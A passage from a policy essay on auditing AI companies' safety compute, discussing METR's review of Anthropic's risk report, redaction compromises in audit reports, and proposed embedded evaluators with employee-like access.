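Despite the restrictions, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

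An auditor can add up chip-hours without much judgment, but deciding whether an experiment was safety research requires the details a company would most want to hide. One compromise would let the company remove a project's methods from the public report, but not its category, its cost or the auditor's disagreement with how the company classified it. The auditor could also publish the share of safety compute it could not describe. If it could describe only 12 of 30 sampled projects, readers would know to treat the safety total with caution.

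*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has since proposed principles for a law, including audits and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Evaluators inside the company could compare the log with what researchers actually do, and might notice a relabelled project that an annual audit would miss. The law would also have to limit what companies can remove from the evaluators' reports, or the public could again get conclusions with little of the evidence behind them.
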